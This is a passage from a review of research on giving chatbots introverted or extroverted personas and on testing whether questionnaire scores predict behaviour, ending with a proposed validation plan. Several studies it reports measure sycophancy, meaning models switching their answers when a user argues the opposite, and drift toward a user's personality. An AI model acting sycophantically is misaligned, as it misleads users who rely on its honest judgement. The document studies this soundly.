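standard deviations. With an *r* of 0.20, a persona that lowers the extraversion score by two standard deviations should change the behaviour by 0.4. A much larger change would be a caricature of an introvert, although some developers may want one.

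A default score is harder to check than an induced one. An evaluator can run a persona prompt hundreds of times, but each model has only one default, so a correlation between default scores and behaviour requires many models. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84}{(\operatorname{artanh} r)^2} + 3$$

By this calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.40 requires 47 models, and detecting one of 0.20 requires 194. Contreras used 25, which is a lot for this field but too few to detect a link as weak as the one typically found between people's test scores and their behaviour.

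### Big Five scores and five kinds of behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* compared models' questionnaire scores at two stages of training, then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. In the first part, six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions each answered every item on the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, across different system prompts and temperatures. The instruction-tuned versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Extraversion scores did not change significantly, but they varied less from run to run, as did scores on most of the other traits.

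For the second part, the researchers gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** The model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Stereotyping:** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- **Overconfidence:** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
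- **Inconsistency:** The model sees its own answer and rates its confidence again.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

They took the expected directions from human studies. For extraversion, these were the expectations and the results with all 12 models combined:

| Behaviour | More extroverted people | Runs with higher extraversion scores |
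|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | More | Less |
| Stereotyping | More | More |
| Overconfidence | More | More |
| Inconsistency | Less | Less |
| Sycophancy | More | More |

Four of the five associations were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. The exception was risk-taking, which human studies consistently link to extraversion. When the researchers looked at each model separately, 58% of the associations with extraversion had the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The other traits ranged from 45% to 62%, and none was clearly better than chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly better than chance, at 82%.

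Weak correlations in humans don't fully explain this. If the true correlation were 0.20, 27 independent runs would show a correlation in the right direction about 84% of the time. A bigger problem is that each separate analysis compared runs of the same model, which differed only in settings and randomness. Instruction-tuned models give similar answers every time, so there was little variation in extraversion from which to predict behaviour.

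Persona prompts avoid this problem because they change the scores a lot. The researchers tested an agreeable persona, which should be more sycophantic, and a self-regulated one, which should take fewer risks. They then checked how well each measure predicted whether a persona was present. In one comparison, the odds of a persona were multiplied by about 52 for each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness, but by only 1.03 for the same increase in sycophancy. Sycophancy was significantly but weakly linked to the agreeable persona under some wordings of the prompt, and risk-taking was not significantly linked to the self-regulated one.

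This is good evidence that a persona can greatly change a model's self-report while leaving its decisions almost unchanged. But the researchers didn't test an introverted or extroverted persona, and their tasks only allowed answers such as a number or "yes". In a conversation, there are more ways for a persona to affect a model's responses.

### A questionnaire about chatbots' own habits

Big Five scores might fail to predict behaviour because the Big Five are the wrong traits for chatbots. Contreras tested this idea with the 300-item questionnaire about chatbots' own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models' answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

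The models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five traits, and three language models judged all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
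| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched what people saw. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. Noise in the human ratings limits how high this correlation can go. The verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-report could only reach about 0.56 (√0.31), and 0.40 is 71% of that. With only 25 models, though, the plausible range for the correlation still includes zero.

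Verbosity is also the closest of the five to talkativeness, the part of extraversion that is easiest to count. Yet models' ratings of their own verbosity barely correlated with how many words they wrote per reply (0.12). A high rating on "Is talkative" may therefore be a poor predictor of how much a chatbot writes by default.

A model's test scores can fail to match its other answers when only the question format changes. In the study that Contreras cites for Mixtral's BFI extraversion score of 2 out of 5, the model scored 5 out of 5 when it had to respond to a described situation. In Contreras's own data, the models' rankings based on ratings were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits.

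The results also suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely on model judges alone. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so a study without human raters would have made the questionnaire look much more accurate than it was.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that its questions were too general. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their intentions and beliefs about a specific act. One example item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a Big Five questionnaire would have items about being cautious in general.

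They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence and stereotyping. In one condition the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in the other they were in separate ones. This table shows the correlations between self-report and behaviour, and how well the behaviour in one condition predicted the behaviour in the other:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
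|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the human figure of about 0.47 for intentions and behaviour. Big Five traits reached at most 0.07 on these tasks. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction. On the stereotyping task, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased sorted the words in a more stereotyped way.

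The sycophancy results show why correlations measured within a single conversation need caution. The questionnaire asked the models to evaluate an approach to the task, and they tended to adopt the approach they had just evaluated. Their answers acted like a weak instruction, and the effect disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between test scores and behaviour across conversations. The correlation for Qwen 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

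Kocielnik and colleagues had each model play 30 characters. This usually made the self-reports more stable between conversations, but it didn't restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

These results are compatible with *The Personality Illusion*. Both studies found that Big Five scores don't predict behaviour, and the positive results came from questions about the exact task, mostly while the answers were still in the conversation. Contreras's findings fit less neatly, because that questionnaire also asked about concrete habits. But it asked about habits in general, and the models answered each item separately from the tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues also found weak links for most models under those conditions.

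It might matter that Contreras compared models with each other, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model. Self-reports could track changes within a model without showing which of two models is more talkative.

For extraversion, it would make sense to replace "Tends to be quiet" with an item like "In this group discussion, I intend to let others speak first", and to run the discussion in a new conversation. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

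### Extraversion in a cooperation game

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested extraversion directly. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. The models played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move.

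The models first played with no personality information, then with their own measured Big Five scores in the prompt. All three cooperated more when given the scores, which should have changed nothing if they simply described the defaults. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round without the scores, but with them it cooperated almost every time with cooperative opponents. Scores in a prompt evidently influence a model even when they match its own questionnaire results, so an evaluator can't assume that a persona set to the default scores will behave like the default.

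The researchers then changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone. The results for extraversion were smaller and differed between models:

| Model | Extraversion set to 1 | Extraversion set to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Less cooperation, especially with opponents that always defected or chose at random | No significant effect |
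| GPT-4o | No significant overall effect | More cooperation, mainly with opponents that always defected |
| GPT-5 | Significant change against all five opponents | Significant change against all five opponents |

In the first two models, the significant effects suggest that extroverts cooperate more. But the researchers had no prediction based on humans for extraversion, as they did for agreeableness, so this result doesn't validate the trait. Continuing to cooperate with someone who always defects isn't obviously extroverted. High extraversion in the models may partly amount to friendliness, which would be another case of the trait overlapping with agreeableness.

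### Longer arguments, but not more influence

We might expect an extrovert to speak up in a group and get their way. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this in debates between three agents, two from a weaker model and one from a stronger model that spoke last. The agents discussed 798 multiple-choice questions over four rounds and decided by majority. The researchers ran the debates with ten pairings of models and prompted either the strong agent or both weak ones to be high or low in extraversion. To measure influence, they counted how often each side's answer won on questions where the two sides had started with different answers.

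The extraversion prompts caused no systematic change in influence or accuracy compared with debates without personas. Their clearest effect was on the length of the agents' justifications, but this is less impressive because the prompts also told the agents how to behave. Less agreeable agents, however, did have more influence. These results suggest that an extroverted persona doesn't automatically bring the assertiveness people associate with extroverts.

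The difference in sentence length also depends on the situation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, agents prompted to be extroverted averaged 17.6 words per sentence in an icebreaker, and introverted ones averaged 14.2. In a negotiation over a refund, the gap shrank from 3.4 words to 1.5. The classifier and the judge model were also worse at distinguishing high from low trait levels in the negotiation. People behave differently in different situations too, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but a test with only small talk will probably overstate how strong a persona is elsewhere.

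Agents with a virtual body can also express a trait through facial expressions, gestures and gaze. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, extroverted agents were more likely to smile broadly and gesture widely during a negotiation. Introverted agents averted their gaze more often, but they also showed "subtle sadness", a side effect developers would want to catch because sadness isn't part of introversion.

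*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) observed agents with more freedom. One that explained things at length averaged 261 words per post or comment and took part in nine communities. Another, whose prompt told it to speak rarely, averaged nine words. The study suggests that brevity and introversion made some agents explore less. This is closer to a real test because visiting communities is a different behaviour from writing short posts. But an agent that seldom posts has fewer chances to appear in a new community, so lower activity may explain the result rather than a preference for solitude.

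### Effects on benchmark performance

A persona could also make a model better or worse at its work. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with steering instead of prompts. They identified neurons that were more active on text showing a high or low level of a trait, then amplified some and suppressed others while the model answered questions from six benchmarks. The main comparison used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

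Extraversion and openness had the two largest effects. Accuracy was on average 10.4 percentage points higher with high extraversion than with low, and it was higher in about 90% of the comparisons. The worst result was for low extraversion on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, where accuracy fell by 39.5 points from an average of about 62%.

All ten settings, including high extraversion, lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard, so the drop under low extraversion doesn't show that introverted chatbots reason badly. All ten also raised scores on a test of following instructions, by 11 to 15 points. Because opposite traits had similar effects, much of the change probably comes from interfering with the neurons rather than from the personality. Low extraversion might also have made the models write shorter reasoning, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

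The effect on reasoning was also much weaker, and close to noise, in a model with 14 billion parameters. The extraversion prompts in Xu and colleagues' debates had no systematic effect on accuracy. A developer who prompts a large chatbot to be introverted therefore has little reason to expect its performance to collapse, but this is easy to check.

### Does a persona stay the same across tasks?

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas based on personality, occupation, happiness or political views. Using each persona, the models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to questions such as "What do you like to do in your free time?". In some conversations they also responded to a follow-up from another model. GPT-4o judged each text on characteristics including whether it sounded introverted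 or extroverted.

They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they are evenly divided. If *P(x)* is the share of texts with label *x* and there are *n* possible labels, then

$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log n}$$

If nine out of ten texts sound introverted and one sounds extroverted, the entropy is 0.47. The entropy is the same if the counts are reversed, so an evaluator also needs to check that most of the texts match the intended persona.

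Models were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts. In conversations, they were not significantly more consistent on characteristics the prompt assigned than on ones it didn't mention. This is partly because Reusens and colleagues counted neutral replies as inconsistent, and an introvert's answer about music may not reveal introversion. Still, a persona that shows up in a questionnaire could be hard to notice in ordinary use.

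The models had difficulty maintaining some traits, such as antagonism and low conscientiousness, but the researchers didn't single out introversion as one of them. In their most detailed results, from Qwen 2.5 32B, every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted, and happy personas seemed more extroverted than sad ones. A developer who asks for a cheerful sales assistant may therefore also get an extroverted one, and some of these associations could work against an instruction to be introverted.

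The format of a behavioural task can also affect the result. Frising (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B along directions that matched Big Five scores. The steering worked reliably when the model had to choose between fixed answers but had limited influence on open-ended text.

### Which extroverted behaviours researchers have tested

The evidence on extraversion is strongest for the amount of text and thinner for everything else:

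| Behaviour | Kind of score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of replies or arguments | Induced | Changes in several studies, but the prompt often asks for it |
| Verbosity | Default | Weak link with human ratings, almost none with word count |
| Risk-taking | Default | No significant link, and the wrong direction |
| Influence in a debate | Induced | No systematic effect |
| Cooperation | Induced | Small effects that differ between models, with no human prediction |
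| Taking part in communities | Induced | Suggestive, but hard to separate from posting less |
| Smiles and gestures | Induced | Expected direction, with signs of sadness in introverts |

The extroverted agents that Samadi and Nixon placed in student discussions also spoke more often, although the surrounding program may have contributed to this.

Several central parts of extraversion still need a proper test, including starting a new topic without being asked, preferring company when working alone would do just as well, and taking the lead in a group that has no leader. These studies also don't show whether an extroverted persona takes more risks, or whether an introverted one becomes less active over a long task.

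### A validation plan for an introverted persona

Suppose a developer wants a mildly introverted study assistant and has calibrated the prompt to a BFI-2 score of 2.43. If the default score is 3.10, the persona has to lower it by 0.84 human standard deviations. If test scores and behaviour correlate at 0.20, as in humans, the expected change in behaviour is only 0.17 standard deviations, which few users would notice. The plan below therefore requires a larger effect than the human correlation predicts. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and the developer should set them before seeing any results.

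1. Prepare four versions of the chatbot: no persona, the introverted persona, an extroverted persona, and no persona with the instruction "Keep your replies short". The last one helps to distinguish introversion from brevity.
2. Give all four versions the BFI-2, with every item in a new conversation. The introverted version should score between 2.2 and 2.7.
3. Choose four behaviours. This plan uses the length of casual replies, raising a new topic after the user says "OK, thanks", proposing the first plan in a group, and messaging a colleague about a task that the chatbot could do alone. The persona prompt must not mention the last three.
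4. Write 40 scenarios for each behaviour and run each scenario five times with every version, always in a new conversation. That makes 3,200 conversations.
5. Try the scenarios on the default version first. If it raises a new topic only 5% of the time, an introverted version can't do so much less often. Rewrite the scenarios until the default rate is between about 30% and 70%.
6. Have people code a sample of the conversations without knowing which version produced them. Use a model judge for the rest only if it agrees with them.
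7. Check for side effects with the BFI-2 neuroticism scale, human ratings of warmth and 1,000 questions from the subjects that the assistant will teach.
8. Repeat the behavioural tests after ten turns of ordinary conversation.

Reply length passes if it is at least 20% below the default. Each of the other behaviours passes if its rate is at least 15 percentage points below the default and also clearly below that of the "keep it short" version. With 200 conversations per version, the margin of error for such a difference is about 10 points, though somewhat larger in practice because five runs of the same scenario aren't independent.

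The persona as a whole passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- The BFI-2 score is in the target range.
- At least two of the three behaviours that the prompt doesn't mention pass.
- At least half of each passing effect remains after ten turns.
- Neuroticism rises by less than 0.4 points, and warmth falls by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale.
- The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes a loss of 5 points or more.

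If only the length of replies changes as expected, the developer has made the chatbot terse rather than introverted. If only the questionnaire score changes, the persona fails. If the introverted and extroverted versions behave alike on a task, either the task can't detect extraversion or the prompts don't affect that behaviour, so the developer should try another task before deciding which.

Here is an invented set of results for the first turn:

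| Behaviour | No persona | Keep it short | Introverted | Extroverted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per casual reply | 120 | 60 | 80 | 150 | Pass |
| Raises a new topic | 52% | 47% | 31% | 70% | Pass |
| Proposes the first plan | 48% | 46% | 43% | 62% | Fail |
| Messages a colleague | 55% | 54% | 36% | 66% | Pass |

This persona passes the behavioural part because two of the three unmentioned behaviours changed enough. Brevity can't explain those changes, since the "keep it short" version wrote even less but raised topics and contacted colleagues almost as often as the default. The persona still takes charge nearly as often as the default. The task can detect a difference in this behaviour, since the extroverted version proposed the first plan much more often. The developer could accurately describe this assistant as quiet and fairly solitary, but would have to revise the prompt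 if the assistant should also let students take the lead.

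## Testing personas in conversation with people

A persona that passes every scripted test can still fail with users. Live conversations show whether people notice and like the intended trait, and whether it lasts through a long exchange. Unlike a script, a human partner chooses the topics, answers unpredictably and has their own personality.

### Whether users notice the trait

Researchers had trouble making a chatbot seem introverted even before they could use large language models. For *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) scripted three chatbots that asked people about their daily stress. The extroverted one sent long, informal messages with emojis and exclamation marks, the introverted one was brief and formal, and the third was meant to be average. Thirty-four people used each chatbot for four days and then rated it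 on the BFI-2's extraversion items.

The extroverted chatbot scored 4.01, the average one 3.41 and the introverted one 3.32. Soto and John's human mean is 3.23, so people saw the "introverted" chatbot as about average in extraversion. They noticed its formal manner but took it as a sign of conscientiousness. All three chatbots also messaged the user every day and asked all the questions, which is not how an introvert usually behaves. Völkel and colleagues suggest that a truly introverted chatbot might wait for the user to start the conversation.

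The same problem appears with a modern model. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, using five adjectives such as "extremely energetic", and gave the chatbot one of five tasks. The chatbots answered three personality questionnaires. Then 500 people each completed a task with one chatbot and rated its personality on a 15-item short form of the BFI-2.

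These are the users' ratings of the chatbots that had an extraversion prompt, ten per cell. The last column covers all 100 chatbots in each task, including those with a prompt for another trait:

| Task | Introverted prompt | Extroverted prompt | Gap | Correlation between self-report and users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with problems in public service work | 2.93 | 4.37 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
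| Travel planning | 2.93 | 4.10 | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| Social support | 3.50 | 3.93 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Job interview | 3.40 | 3.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Guided learning | 3.60 | 3.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.73 points, whereas GPT-4o's questionnaire score moved by 3.88 when Serapio-García and colleagues used similar adjectives. Users therefore seem not to notice most of the change that a questionnaire measures. With only ten ratings per cell, the three smaller gaps could be due to chance. The introverted chatbots averaged 3.27, almost the same as Völkel and colleagues' scripted one.

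Across all 500 chatbots, self-reported extraversion correlated at only 0.20 with the extraversion users perceived. The three questionnaires agreed closely with each other on extraversion (0.82 to 0.90), so the self-reports were consistent but were weak predictors of users' impressions.

The study's design explains some of this. Each chatbot had only one rater, who answered three items on extraversion, and four-fifths of the chatbots had no extraversion prompt. But agreeableness had the same disadvantages and still reached 0.58. Users evidently find it much easier to tell a kind chatbot from a rude one than to tell a quiet one from an outgoing one while it is helping them with a task.

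The averages also matter for the default persona. Users rated the 500 chatbots 3.72 on extraversion on average, while the chatbots' self-ratings averaged 2.94, a much larger gap than for any other trait. The published means imply that users rated the 400 chatbots without an extraversion prompt about 3.74 on average. That is 0.64 standard deviations above Soto and John's human mean, which counts as extroverted under the half-a-deviation rule. In the cooperation study, by contrast, GPT-4o's self-reported extraversion was average.

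This doesn't cleanly measure the default, because each of those chatbots had some other trait set to an extreme. The norm also comes from self-ratings rather than ratings by strangers. Still, a helper has to greet the user, ask questions and keep the task moving, and people may read that as extroversion whatever the chatbot scores on a questionnaire.

### Whether it lasts

A conversation can also change the chatbot. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, simulated this with two models talking to each other. GPT-4o mini played a user with an exaggerated personality, such as "Chronically Cynical", in a situation such as a complaint to a company. One of seven models played the chatbot, which had a helper's role but no assigned personality. Each spoke ten times. The chatbot answered a 50-item IPIP questionnaire before the conversation and afterwards, the second time with the transcript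 in its context. The researchers repeated this procedure 1,000 times per model.

The more extroverted the user was, the more the chatbot's extraversion score tended to rise, with an average correlation of 0.31. The correlation was stronger for agreeableness (0.38) and conscientiousness (0.34). Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, adapted less to a user's extraversion.

A correlation of 0.31 could arise even if every chatbot became more extroverted, as long as the increase tended to be smaller with introverted users. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots became introverted when they talked to introverts. The effect is also modest. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.44 points on a five-point scale, so a user one standard deviation more extroverted goes with an extra shift of about 0.14 points (0.31 × 0.44).

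In a longer test with Mistral Small 3, where each side spoke 30 times, extraversion settled within the first five turns, so evaluators don't need very long conversations to catch this kind of drift. Preventing it is harder. Xing and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini not to change its personality or imitate the user did not significantly reduce the effect, while telling it to mirror the user made the effect stronger.

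They also looked for the effect in 600 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini read each conversation, answered the questionnaire as if it had been the chatbot, and estimated the user's personality. The chatbot's and user's extraversion scores correlated at 0.38, but the same model produced both from the same text, so a lively exchange could raise them together. The shifts were about half as large as in the simulations, probably because real users are less extreme than simulated personas such as "Chronically Cynical".

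All of these shifts are changes in self-report, which are hard to interpret given Zou and colleagues' results. A chatbot that has just read ten cheerful messages may rate itself as more outgoing without writing any differently. The simulations also tested default personas, not assigned ones. Assigned personas can drift back towards the default, so a mildly introverted assistant could be influenced by both its default and its user. To measure either effect, researchers would need people to rate the same chatbot early and late in a conversation.

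### Which level users prefer

Of the 34 participants in Völkel and colleagues' study, 21 ranked the extroverted chatbot first, 7 the average one and 6 the introverted one. Those who liked the extroverted chatbot mostly called it friendly, while others found it annoying or unprofessional.

People's behavior was less clear-cut. They wrote about 36 words per stressful event to the average chatbot and 16 more to the introverted one, a significant increase. The increase for the extroverted chatbot was about 9 words and not significant. So a less popular chatbot can still get people to open up, which may matter more than popularity in a stress diary.

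More recent evidence favours moderate personalities, though it concerns more than extraversion. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults plan a day in New York with GPT-4o, in a chat of at most ten minutes. The chatbot had all five traits set low for 50 people, medium for 50 and high for 50, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The prompts combined a description of each trait with style instructions, such as when to use exclamation marks.

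Asked about cultural activities, the low chatbot suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art in one plain sentence. The high one began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!" These are the average ratings:

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
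| Intention to use it (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

On likeability, the medians were 4.0, 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5. The medium chatbot was significantly better than the low one on all six measures, but better than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation. The gap in trust between medium and high was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so high expression may well lower trust somewhat, but this experiment was too small to show it.

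Some users disliked the high chatbot, and one compared it to "a teenage cheerleader". In an interview with the university's news service, Desai suggested that it came across as trying too hard.

The experiment can't show that chatbots should be moderately extroverted, because it varied all five traits together. The low chatbot was introverted, but it was also disagreeable, careless, emotionally unstable and incurious, and hardly anyone would want a travel planner with those other traits even if it were extroverted.

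Zou and colleagues' travel-planning results suggest that conscientiousness and agreeableness mattered more than extraversion. Users' overall experience correlated at 0.76 with how conscientious they found the chatbot, at 0.71 with how agreeable and at only 0.28 with how extroverted. In the other four tasks, the correlation for extraversion was between −0.05 and 0.26. These figures don't prove that conscientiousness improved the experience, because users who enjoyed a conversation may have rated the chatbot higher on every trait. But that should have raised the correlation for extraversion too.

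Rahman and Desai justify changing the traits together by noting that they are positively related in people. Changing them together makes the characters somewhat more natural, but it doesn't help a developer who has to set only one trait.

The paper also reports a 96.5% match between intended and measured extraversion. This figure comes from the models' own answers, so it does not show that users saw what the designers intended. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash completed the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire, under all 243 combinations of low, medium and high trait levels. A result counted as a match if the score fell in the intended third of the scale.

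Most of the misses came from medium settings, and at most about one in ten medium settings missed its target. The participants never rated the chatbots' extraversion, so the experiment doesn't show how extroverted the popular medium chatbot seemed to them.

### Whether a chatbot should resemble its user

If people prefer chatbots with personalities like their own, no single default personality is best, and products should adapt to each user. Psychologists call this preference similarity-attraction, and they have good evidence for it in human relationships.

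The largest test of the idea for extraversion found no benefit. In *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model for three to five minutes. The prompt made the assistant extroverted or introverted and had it argue for or against the proposition. Before the conversation, participants answered the BFI-2's extraversion items and gave their own opinion.

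Averaged over all participants, the assistant's manner made little difference:

| Measure | Introverted assistant | Extroverted assistant | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1–5) | 3.03 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.60 | No (p = 0.064) |
| Competence (1–5) | 3.82 | 3.90 | No |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | No |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.68 | 6.25 | Yes |
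| Change in the user's opinion towards the assistant's | 0.200 | 0.198 | No |

Introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted assistant similar ratings. Introverts found the introverted assistant less competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than extroverts did, which is the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts.

These effects were small. Eder and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity on a common scale and found that sharing the user's personality had an effect of −0.07 on trust, while sharing the user's opinion had an effect of +0.22. The results for competence and satisfaction were similar.

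The paper suggests that introverts may struggle to keep a discussion going with a hesitant partner, while extroverts readily fill the gaps. If so, the result might not apply when a user only wants a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet. The paper also suggests that people may have become used to extroverted assistants and now expect them. The experiment had no version without a persona, so it can't show whether either persona was better or worse than GPT-5's default.

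It is also unclear whether people recognised the introverted assistant as introverted, because nobody asked the participants. The assistant did score 1.13 on the BFI-2, against 5.00 for the extroverted one, and a GPT-5 judge identified the intended manner in 47 of 50 simulated conversations.

Participants rated how similar the assistant was to them, and introverts felt less similar to the introverted assistant than extroverts did. Perhaps the introverts saw a dull conversation partner instead of a fellow introvert. The study is good evidence against using prompts to match an assistant's personality to the user's, but weaker evidence about what would happen if users noticed the match.

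*Vibe Check* seems to contradict this. Its participants gave higher ratings when their own Big Five scores were closer to the chatbot's settings, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.30. For extraversion alone, a larger difference between participant and chatbot correlated with lower likeability (−0.27), perceived intelligence (−0.23) and trust (−0.20). Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* presents the similarity effect as a main result.

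But the medium chatbot was closer to most people by design. Rahman and Desai assigned it a score of 3 on every trait, so on a five-point scale nobody could be more than 2 points away. The low and high chatbots, at 1 and 5, could be up to 4 points away. If people liked the medium chatbot for any reason, closeness would appear to predict liking. Once the researchers accounted for the chatbot's level, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and no significant amount of the variation in the other measures they reported.

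Völkel and colleagues recruited introverts, extroverts and people in between, and found no significant link between participants' traits and the chatbot they wanted to use again. Their sample was too small to rule out a weak link. The three experiments together give developers little reason to build chatbots that infer users' extraversion and imitate it.

### Choosing a default level

Rahman and Desai recommend starting with medium expression and letting users adjust it. That is a sensible choice for extraversion, but mostly because the alternatives look worse. An introverted manner made GPT-5 seem colder without making it seem more competent, and very expressive chatbots irritated some people in both *Vibe Check* and the 2022 study.

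A developer can lower a chatbot's extraversion without lowering its other traits. The prompt could ask for fewer exclamation marks, less small talk and more room for the user to lead, while still asking the chatbot to be kind and thorough. Zou and colleagues' figures suggest that users would miss thoroughness more than enthusiasm.

The default extraversion of current chatbots may already be near the medium level. Rahman and Desai also gave the Mini-IPIP to four models without a persona, 30 times each. Extraversion averaged 3.26 for DeepSeek V3, 3.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.65 for GPT-4o and 3.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Claude's score was in the top third of the scale, by a small margin. Agreeableness was between 4.64 and 5.00. If these chatbots seem too intense, their extraversion is probably not the main reason.

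Compared with people, however, all four models are extroverted. The study's 150 participants took the same questionnaire and averaged 2.63 on extraversion, with a standard deviation of 1.09. The models scored between 0.58 (DeepSeek) and 0.98 (Claude) standard deviations above that average.

The participants may have been unusually introverted, though. All four experiments with human users recruited from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and Völkel and colleagues found few extroverts when they screened 181 people there. A more outgoing public might be more tolerant of a lively chatbot.

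Companies have let users choose a chatbot's style, or changed it for everyone, but not in terms of the Big Five. Microsoft's Bing chat offered three personality styles in 2023, and OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it was making its model warmer and friendlier. A "friendly" setting may change agreeableness more than extraversion. Rahman and Desai have released their prompts and a website where people can build a chatbot by setting each of the five traits. A product might need only a simpler control, such as a button for telling the chatbot it is too talkative.

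A direct test of the default would compare the unprompted chatbot with introverted, medium and extroverted versions while holding the other four Big Five traits steady. Users would rate the chatbot's extraversion and how much they liked it. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions takes about 175 people per version, or 700 for all four. The test should include both a discussion and a practical task, since a quiet chatbot may be poor at debating but still good at planning a trip.
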